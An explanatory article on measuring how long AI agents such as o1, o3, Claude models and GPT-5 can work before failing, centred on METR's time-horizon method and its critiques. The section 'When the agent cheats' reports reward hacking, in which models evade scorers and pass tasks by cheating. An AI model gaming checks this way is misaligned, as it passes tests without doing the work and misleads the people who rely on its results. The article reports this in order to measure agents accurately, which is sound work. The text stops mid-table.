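# How long AI agents could work before failing, from o1 to GPT-5

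## What a long agent run is and how its length is counted

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model picks an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model stops or the run reaches a limit. In a long run, the loop repeats many times without human intervention. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The model could not yet call tools through OpenAI's API. A year later, AI companies were reporting coding runs that lasted hours.

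How long these models could work before failing depends on how length is measured. Researchers of the period used at least four measures: the time a skilled person would need for the same work, the real time that passed during the run, the number of steps or tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), and the time that passed in a simulated world.

### One small task, step by step

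Suppose a programmer types: "Invoices issued in February of a leap year get the wrong due date. Fix it." A model on its own can only produce text, so another program has to stand between it and the computer. That program is the scaffold, or "harness" in OpenAI's vocabulary. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the invoice job would pass through it roughly like this:

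1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the working folder and the programmer's request, and sends it to the model.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run a command that prints the file with the date code. The scaffold runs the command, adds the file's text to the end of the prompt and sends everything back.
3. The model requests an edit to the file, and the scaffold makes it.
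4. The model requests a run of the project's tests. One fails, with the message that the due date should be 14 March and came out as 15 March.
5. That message is now in the prompt. The model requests a second edit, then another run of the tests, which pass.
6. The model replies in ordinary prose that the bug is gone. The reply contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

The invoice job took five tool calls and six calls to the model. Nobody set the order of the steps beforehand, and Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses this to distinguish an agent from a "workflow", in which developers fix the path in code. It stresses that an agent needs "ground truth" from its surroundings at each step, and says coding is a good fit because tests supply it. It also warns that errors can compound. In this job, the first wrong edit did little harm because a test caught it a moment later. A wrong edit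 that no test covers stays in the code, and later steps build on it.

Codex resends the whole history with every call, adding whatever has happened since the last one. Bolin acknowledges that the amount of data sent therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the history after 100 steps holds 100,000 tokens, but Codex has sent about five million in total. OpenAI's servers can reuse their earlier computation for the unchanged beginning of each prompt, so the compute needed to run the model grows roughly in proportion to the conversation's length.

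Reuse does not help with the other limit, the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, input and output together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a window of 200,000 tokens. A run that adds 1,000 tokens per step would fill it after 200 steps. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single request.

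To get past that point, a scaffold has to discard some of the history. Codex uses compaction, which replaces the history with a much shorter stand-in. In an early version, the user had to type a command, and the model then wrote a summary that became the new starting prompt. Later versions compact automatically once the history passes a set size. Compaction does not undo any work, because the edited files stay on disk, but it can lose the reason for an edit or the exact wording of an error from two hours earlier. Other scaffolds use cruder methods. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test in which agents run a simulated vending machine, gave the model only the most recent 30,000 tokens in most experiments, plus a scratchpad and two databases where it could keep notes.

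Because an agent that can run commands could delete the wrong folder, developers often put it in a container, an isolated software environment where it can install programs and run code without touching the rest of the machine. Containers also let a tester start every attempt from the same state. The isolation covers only what someone has set it up to cover. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox covers the command-line tool that comes with Codex, but that tools a user connects from outside have to enforce their own limits.

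How long a run lasts depends on both the model and the scaffold's settings. Anthropic recommends stopping conditions such as a maximum number of iterations. Backlund and Petersson's program prolonged runs by sending a reminder to keep going whenever the model replied without using a tool, up to a cap of 2,000 messages. A job that would have ended at step 6 in Codex would have continued in their program.

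### The models, in order of release

These are the models that come up most often in the evidence, with what each one changed for long runs.

- 12 September 2024, o1-preview. OpenAI (2024), in *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview*, described a model trained to try different strategies and notice its own mistakes before answering. It had no web browsing, and no function calling (OpenAI's term for tool calls) for developers.
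- December 2024, o1. The version for developers, dated 17 December, added function calling, as OpenAI (2024) announced in *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers*. From then on a developer could put an OpenAI reasoning model into a standard tool loop.
- 24 February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's first "hybrid" model could answer at once or reason first. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, noted that it could write up to 64,000 tokens in one reply when reasoning, or 128,000 with a special setting. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its command-line coding agent, on the same day.
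- 16 April 2025, o3. OpenAI (2025), in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, said that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to use tools as well as how. The model could search, run code and search again in the middle of its reasoning. The typical result was still an answer in under a minute.
- 22 May 2025, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic promoted it for coding work that goes on for hours.
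- 7 August 2025, GPT-5. The research nonprofit METR estimated that it could do software tasks of about 2 hours 17 minutes, in human working time, half the time; the figure stands in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.
- 15 September 2025, GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI trained this version of GPT-5 further for coding inside Codex, and claimed runs of more than seven hours for it.

Each of these models' results depends on both the model and the scaffold around it. METR picks a scaffold for each model after trials on a small set of practice tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR slightly modified its usual scaffold for o1-preview and o1.

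### Four clocks for one run

METR states its figure for GPT-5 in human working time. It pays skilled people to do tasks, records how long they take, and then estimates the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. METR explains in its FAQ that the horizon is "a measure of the difficulty of a task", not of how long agents can act on their own, and the time an agent spends does not enter into it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, because they often write the code in one go and have less to look up. An agent with a two-hour horizon might therefore run for well under an hour.

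Run time is the time that passes from when an agent starts until it stops. It is the easiest number to collect but probably the hardest to interpret, because a slow server lengthens a run, and so does an agent that repeats steps without making progress. METR does not report run time because it varies so much with the company serving the model and the exact set-up.

Slow servers don't affect counts of steps or tokens, but the scaffold does, because one program may let the model issue three commands in a single step where another allows one. Simulated time exists only in tests that have their own calendar. In *Vending-Bench*, each tool moves the calendar forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, and another tool skips to the next morning.

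The same test shows how much the four measures can differ. o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, had the longest run in simulated time. Backlund and Petersson give tokens and clock hours for most of their runs but not for this one, so the rows for those two measures show typical values.

| Way of counting | Length of the run |
|---|---|
| Human working time | about 16½ hours (extrapolated) |
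| Run time | 5 to 10 hours |
| Steps and tokens | 2,000 messages (the cap), about 25 million tokens |
| Simulated time | 222 days |

The human figure is the least reliable. One person played the same game for five hours and reached day 67, and at that pace day 222 would take about 16½ hours. But that person was still learning the rules, and one person's pace is weak evidence of how long others would take. The token figure averages 12,500 tokens a message, far more than an order for soft drinks would need, so it presumably includes the history that the model reread at every call.

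Simulated days are the easiest measure of run length to inflate, because an agent can skip to the next morning with one tool call. o3-mini went through stretches in which it did little else. The shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, covered about 18 simulated days in 1,076 messages, or roughly 60 messages a day. o3-mini's longest run averaged 9 messages a day, so it covered twelve times as many simulated days with less than twice as many messages.

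A deeper difference between the first unit and the others is the kind of task they measure. METR wants each task to be a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split up, so it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical multi-hour task is a debugging job in which each fix exposes a new problem. Backlund and Petersson instead made every sub-task simple, so that any difficulty would come from keeping track of orders, stock and prices for months. METR's design mostly tests how hard a problem an agent can solve, while theirs mostly tests how long it can keep doing easy things properly. A model could do well on either and badly on the other, which is a good reason not to convert hours from one study into days from another.

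### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

For someone delegating work, an agent's reliability is how consistently it succeeds when given the same task again. Language models generate text partly at random, so two runs from an identical start can go differently. One success therefore shows that the agent can do the task but doesn't show how often it will succeed.

Two measures pull these apart. The older one, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Take an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and give it four independent attempts:

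- pass@4 = 1 − (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.992, or about 99%
- pass^4 = 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.240, or about 24%

Both lines describe the same agent. The first number matters to a programmer with a good set of tests, because she can run the agent four times and keep a version that passes. An airline needs the second, because four customers with the same request all expect the right ticket. The 70% is realistic for the period, since OpenAI reported 73.5% for o1 on the retail part of *τ-bench*.

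An agent's true success rate is unknown, so Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from repeated trials. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, they divide the number of ways to pick k trials from the c successes by the number of ways to pick k from all n. They do this for each task and then average over tasks, which greatly affects the result. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1, succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single try and on about 25% in all of eight tries. If its chance had been 61% on every task, the second figure would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. The actual figure was higher because GPT-4o succeeded nearly every time on some tasks and hardly ever on others.

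METR found the same pattern on longer work. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Assuming a 50% success rate on the mixed third, pass^4 over the whole group is about 35% and pass@4 about 65%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would score 6% and 94%. Retrying therefore helps less than the simple formula predicts, and requiring repeated success lowers the score less. A user who knew in advance which tasks GPT-5 always completes could rely on it for those two-hour jobs, but the average success rate does not identify them.

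Evidence on repeated success comes mostly from short tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that *τ-bench* tasks take minutes and that SWE-bench, a widely used test built from real software bug reports, scores only one attempt at each task. METR, however, runs each of its long tasks six times under its current procedure, and publishes an 80% horizon alongside the 50% one. It has no 99% horizon. METR explains that measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could substantially change the result.

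## Benchmarks timed against human experts

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated METR's 50% time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* by timing people on a set of tasks, running agents on the same tasks and fitting a curve to the results. Each step can introduce error, and the combined uncertainty for GPT-5 gives an interval from just under two hours to eight hours.

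### Timing the people

The original suite has 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps, such as choosing a file or completing one word of code, that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Kwa and colleagues wrote them to place models as weak as GPT-2, from 2019, on the scale. Ninety-seven come from HCAST, a collection of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take one minute to 30 hours. The other seven are RE-Bench's machine-learning research problems, which take eight hours each.

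| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Write graphics-processor code that makes a program for testing trades 30 times faster |

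Every task has an automatic scorer and requires little background knowledge, so a newcomer and an agent start on roughly equal terms. Most real work is messier, and agents did worse on the messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict.

METR calls the people it times baseliners. They were professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, and they worked in the same computing environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating, and paid bonuses for success and for beating other baseliners' times. The paper draws on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours of work.

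For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful human times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours, because √(1 × 4) = 2, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because it predicts agents' results better and because human times vary multiplicatively, with a few people taking several times as long as the rest. For 21 tasks without a usable human time, a researcher estimated one. On RE-Bench, baseliners had eight hours to score as high as they could, so the length of those tasks is set at eight hours.

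Only successful attempts count towards a task's length. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded, and the success rate on the longer tasks was often below half. Kwa and colleagues calculated the professional baseliners' time horizon the same way as the models' and got about an hour and a half. The time horizons of o3 and GPT-5 are longer, but Kwa and colleagues warn against comparing models with the baseliners in this way. The payment scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up on a hard task and moving to the next one, so many of the failures are weak evidence about the baseliners' skill.

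### From runs to a horizon

Each agent attempted each task about eight times, with the same tools as the baseliners, mainly Python and a command line. Token limits were high enough that success rates levelled off before agents reached them. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what an expert would be paid for the same job.

o1 needed extra help. It struggled with tools in the ordinary scaffold, so METR ran it in another, called Triframe. At each step there, the model writes a plan, proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, and then scores all six twice. Triframe runs the command with the best average. METR also put two to three weeks of an engineer's time into getting good performance out of o1, so its result reflects more than the bare model.

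The next stage turns each score into a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a sliding scale, the pass mark is the target the baseliners had, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. With partial credit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would be nearly two hours instead of about one, because averaging half marks is easier than matching a professional half the time. On RE-Bench, o3's average success rate was 40%, compared with 7% for o1 and 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

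METR then has, for each agent, a list of tasks with a human time and a success rate for each. It fits this curve to the list:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- p is the probability that the agent succeeds in one run at the task.
- t is the task's human time.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon, which METR is trying to find.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- log is the natural logarithm. It makes the step from 10 to 20 minutes count the same as the step from 4 to 8 hours.
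- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, log h − log t is zero, so p = σ(0) = ½. Shorter tasks make this difference positive and raise p above ½.

The fit finds, separately for each agent, the h and β that make the agent's actual results most likely. In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry gives the quantity to be maximised as the sum over all tasks of w × [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)], where S is the share of runs that succeeded. The weight w is 1/√n for a task in a family of n similar ones, so sixteen crossword puzzles of different sizes would count as much as four unrelated tasks.

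With h and β in hand, METR can read off the horizon for any success rate. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's original estimates for GPT-5 were about 137 minutes at 50% and about 26 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of roughly 0.83. The rest of GPT-5's curve follows:

| Human time of task | GPT-5's chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
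| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

On this curve, GPT-5's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at two hours. It fails about one run in seven on tasks that take human experts 15 minutes, and succeeds in about one run in four on tasks that take them a full working day. One possible explanation for this decline is a constant risk of failure per minute of work.

METR estimates the uncertainty in the horizon h by randomly resampling its data, first the task families, then the tasks within them, then the runs, and refitting the curve. It repeats this thousands of times and uses the range containing the middle 95% of the results as its interval. A wide interval means that a different selection of similar tasks could have given a quite different horizon.

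### The horizons in two editions

In January 2026 METR released a second edition, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It re-estimated 14 models, including four of the five below. The figures are minutes of human working time at 50% success, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | January 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 39 | not in the comparison |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
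| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |

The figure for o1 is from Kwa and colleagues, who give it as 39.21 minutes in a table without intervals.

Other time horizons have been published for the same models, so a figure is hard to compare with others unless its edition is given. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes, and the revised abstract puts o3 at around 110. Some of the differences come from the evaluation software rather than the tasks. METR moved its runs from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. On the original tasks, o3 scored 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. METR thinks the scaffold in Vivaria suited o3 slightly better.

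The intervals overlap so much that the lower end for GPT-5 in the second edition, 117 minutes, is below the central estimate for o3. The table can still help rank the models, because they all face the same tasks and a suite that happens to be easy for its length raises all their horizons. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the trend across models more than any single horizon. By the same reasoning, the claim that GPT-5 could handle longer tasks than o1 is much safer than the claim that it could handle tasks of three and a half hours.

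All the figures in the table also predate a correction. Until 3 March 2026, METR's program subtracted a penalty of β² from ten times the sum given above, a common way to keep a fitted slope from becoming extreme. This unintentionally made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model has many successes on short tasks and few long tasks to fail, so a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. A full 20% cut would lower GPT-5's horizon from 214 minutes to 171, so its corrected value probably lies between the two.

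The change of edition also altered METR's estimates of the speed of progress. METR expresses this speed as a doubling time, the number of days it takes for the best models' horizon to double.

| Models in the trend | Original suite | January 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is the same in both columns partly because METR kept its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling times in the other rows are shorter because the new task suite lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's. In the paper, the doubling time for the whole period was 207 days at 50% success and 204 days at 80%, so the two horizons grew at about the same rate.

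The original estimates rose from 39 minutes for o1 (December 2024) to 138 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). That is 1.8 doublings in about eight months, or one every four and a half months, which is faster than the long-run trend. This rate is uncertain because it is based on only two models.

### Half the time, on which tasks?

GPT-5's mix of tasks it always completed and tasks it always failed is typical of METR's data. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian measured how often all of an AI's runs at a task had the same result. If each run succeeded independently with the probability given by the fitted curve, this would happen for about 60% of the AI-task pairs. It happened for 83%, so something other than task length decides many of the outcomes.

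Someone who needs better than even odds can use the 80% horizon, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The gap has since widened for the most capable models. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes in METR's corrected data, but an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in Barry's figures.

Some of that gap may come from the shape of the curve. A steep logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, but models do sometimes fail them. A few such failures make the fitted slope shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. Barry tested this by treating Opus 4.6 as if it had never failed a task under 15 minutes. Although this made its results strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

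In the 2025 LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, even though it succeeded on close to 60% of tasks between one and two hours long and on none between two and four. The raw results suggest that its success rate fell to 50% at a somewhat longer task length, and dropped much more steeply after that.

METR's reply, in effect, is that Barry tried the alternatives and published the results. He fitted curves that allow more failures on easy tasks, curves with a common slope for all models, and several with no fixed shape. For recent models, reasonable choices lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Nearly all the estimates stayed inside the published intervals. The curves with a common slope best predicted results on tasks not used to fit them. That suggests METR has too little data to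 estimate a separate slope for each model, and 80% horizons depend heavily on the slope.

### How good are the human times?

The second edition more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for 6 of the 14 in the first edition, but for only 5 of the 31 in the second, and relied on estimates for the other 26.

Barry estimated how far off such times might be by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing METR's estimates with measured times where it had both. About 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. A task listed at eight hours could easily be a three-hour one. The longest listed times are especially suspect because the most extreme values in noisy data are usually exaggerated.

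METR found that this kind of noise had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models released before Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), which include those from o1 to GPT-5. It may have inflated the horizon of Opus 4.6 considerably. Barry's central guess is that a correction would lower that horizon by about 30%, but he can't rule out anything from zero to 60%. The same noise lowers 80% horizons for nearly every model, perhaps by a fifth, so GPT-5's 26 minutes may be slightly too low.

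The human times could be systematically wrong as well as noisy, and an experiment in the original paper shows how large the error could be. Kwa and colleagues repeated their calculation on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the bug-fixing test SWE-bench, using other people's estimates of how long each fix should take an engineer familiar with the code. When METR's own baseliners tried four of the fixes marked as under 15 minutes, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

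| Model | METR's tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

Measured with those estimates, the horizon doubled about every 70 days. The older GPT-4 model lost most of its horizon because it could manage only the easy fixes, and the annotators had badly underestimated how long those took. o1's horizon rose slightly. People who know a codebase work far faster than newcomers. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff on issues in METR's own code. METR recommends treating a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and says its times probably overstate how long an expert would need.

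A more recent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), found a bias in the other direction. If half the people who try a "two-hour" task never finish it, the task is presumably harder than two hours. Counting these failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 up or down. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. ErnestScribbler notes that the growth rate could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data to test this.

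### The choice of tasks

The estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between the two editions, though the model itself hadn't changed. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, had faulty scorers or were easy to cheat on. It attributes the change in estimates mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and says the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The new estimate of 214 minutes is within the old interval of 68 to 281 minutes.

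A few tasks can shift a model's estimated time horizon, because few tasks lie near any one model's horizon. In its original evaluation of GPT-5, METR found that leaving out seven faulty tasks would raise the estimate by about 28%. *how to game the metr plot* counts 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 succeeded about half the time. The post also notes that the topics of those tasks are public, so a company could train on similar problems and lengthen its model's horizon, perhaps without meaning to.

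METR looked for signs of this by leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10%, in either direction. But Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the change removed its high scores on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks for memorised answers found none. Barry concludes that a handful of tasks can swing a horizon, much as the critics had said. He regards the selection of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. He defends the published intervals on the grounds that they already include this uncertainty, which is true and explains why they are so wide.

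Nguyen and Fithian criticize METR's time scale, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. To check this, they estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 AIs, much as exam boards grade questions by who gets them right, and compared difficulty with human time. Difficulty rises with human time over most of the range but is nearly constant between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes a few minutes.

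A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A new curve that allows for the flat stretch predicted held-out results better than METR's method in all twelve tests. It changed the estimated horizons of AIs that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 generation, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's intervals. The two curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs.

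The comparison between o1 and GPT-5 is therefore still fairly reliable, because both sit above the flat stretch, o1 at 39 minutes and GPT-5 at two hours or more. The earlier climb, from GPT-4's few minutes to o1's 39, looks larger in minutes than it was in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the AIs' estimated ability directly, without converting it to time, and after rescaling got almost exactly METR's original chart. METR's numbers may thus rank ability well even where the minutes are off.

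### When the agent cheats

Automatic scorers can miss violations that their designers didn't anticipate. One RE-Bench problem is to build a language model without using certain operations, including division. Kwa and colleagues saw models reintroduce the forbidden operations indirectly, in a way the scorer could not detect. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. In this case, it did not meaningfully affect the results.

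Cheating affects the results for some later models. METR now searches every set of runs for cheating, using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspected cases before settling the scores. Rescoring a cheating run as a failure lowers S, the success rate in the formula. If an agent passes an eight-hour task in four runs out of six, but two of those four involved cheating, its success rate on that task drops from 67% to 33%. There are few long tasks, so changes of that size on several of them lower the whole right-hand side of the curve.

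METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, when it counted runs in which the model cheated as failures. Counting those runs as successes raised the estimate by 42%, to 3 hours 50 minutes.

The higher figure counts cheating as success. The lower one may be too strict, because an agent that cheated might have completed the task honestly if it had no shortcut. The lower figure still seems the better guide for someone delegating real work, where a program that passes its tests without doing its job is a failure. The problem persists in newer models, and METR said its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

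### Where the scale stands now

The models of 2026 are almost too capable for METR's task suite to measure. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it gave only a lower bound of 16 hours and noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, and the best models fail too few of the long tasks for METR to tell at what length their success rate would fall to half.

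On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds far longer tasks than those in the old suite and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

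Models did worse on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap extends to ordinary work inside AI companies. He reports that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete inside the company at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations of METR's chart.

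## Why success falls as tasks lengthen

On METR's fitted curve, GPT-5 succeeds at 94% of five-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. An eight-hour task consists largely of smaller tasks, and an agent that can do each of them often still fails at the whole. The simplest explanation is that a longer task gives the agent more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result.

### The chance of a run without a slip

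Suppose that a task takes n steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability p regardless of what came before, and that a single wrong step makes the whole task fail. The agent succeeds only if it gets step 1 right, and step 2, and so on up to step n. Because the steps are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(success) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

Solving pⁿ = s for n gives the number of steps at which success falls to a target rate s, n = ln s / ln p.

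| Per-step reliability (p) | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | below 0.01% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

If an agent's error rate per step falls to a tenth, it can complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore hide progress. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a test of single steps, but it increases the task length an agent can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693. That length roughly doubles each time the error rate halves, even though each halving adds less to single-step accuracy than the one before.

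Pessimists have used the same reasoning. Sinha and colleagues note that their assumptions resemble those in a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide about large language models (LLMs) titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

### What repair changes

The formula doesn't account for agents repairing some of their errors. In the invoice job, a failed test exposed the wrong edit, and the model corrected it.

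If an agent immediately notices and fixes a share r of its errors, the probability that a step does lasting damage falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). With p at 99% and r at 80%, it falls from 1% to 0.2%. The chance of getting through 100 steps then rises from 37% to 82%, and the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 346. Catching four in five errors has the same effect as making a fifth as many, except that the repairs take extra steps.

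If an agent can repair mistakes only immediately, its success rate per step rises, but its chance of completing the task still falls towards zero as n grows. If it can also repair them at any later step, that chance can level off above zero. For example, if an agent has a 1% chance of breaking a working program at each step and a 10% chance of fixing a broken one, the program will work 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01) = 91% of the time in the long run. The agent has no 50% horizon because its success rate never falls that low.

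Real agents presumably fall somewhere in between, because some errors give no sign that anything is wrong. A failing test can reveal a bug, but if an agent misreads an instruction and bases its tests on the same misreading, the tests won't reveal the mistake.

### A half-life for GPT-5

METR measures tasks in human minutes, so comparing the model with its results requires a version that runs on time instead of steps. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Call this failure rate λ. If one cuts a task of t minutes into very thin slices and multiplies the chances of surviving each slice, the product becomes

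S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h), where h = ln 2 / λ

The probability of success on a task of length t is S(t) = 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% time horizon. Radioactive decay follows the same curve, with h as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

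With GPT-5's original 50% horizon of 137 minutes as h, λ is 0.693/137, or about 0.5% per human minute. The model then predicts an 80% horizon of

137 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 137 × 0.322 ≈ 44 minutes

This is well above METR's estimate of 26 minutes. An eight-hour task lasts 480/137 = 3.5 half-lives, so the predicted success rate is 2^(−3.5), or about 9%. METR's logistic curve gives 26%.

| Human time of task | Constant failure rate | METR's logistic curve |
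|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 98% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 93% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 74% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 30% | 39% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 26% |

GPT-5 does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than an agent with a true half-life of 137 minutes would. Part of the difference may come from the penalty that made METR's original curves too shallow. The eight-hour figure also comes from a fitted curve, and METR had few tasks that long.

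Ord wrote before GPT-5 existed. His best example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.25, which he considered close enough to the predicted 0.322 given the noise. GPT-5's ratio is lower, at 0.19.

Ord noticed that the human results didn't match a constant failure rate. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded about 6% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but pointed out that the data also mixed people of different ability.

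### When tasks differ in difficulty

A mixture of tasks could also explain GPT-5's curve. Suppose GPT-5 had a constant failure rate throughout each task, but a much higher rate on some tasks than on others. For example, at every task length, it could have a half-life of 7 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%.

| Human time | Forgiving tasks | Unforgiving tasks | All tasks | METR's curve |
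|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 minutes | 96% | 55% | 79% | 80% |
| 137 minutes | 80% | 4% | 50% | 50% |
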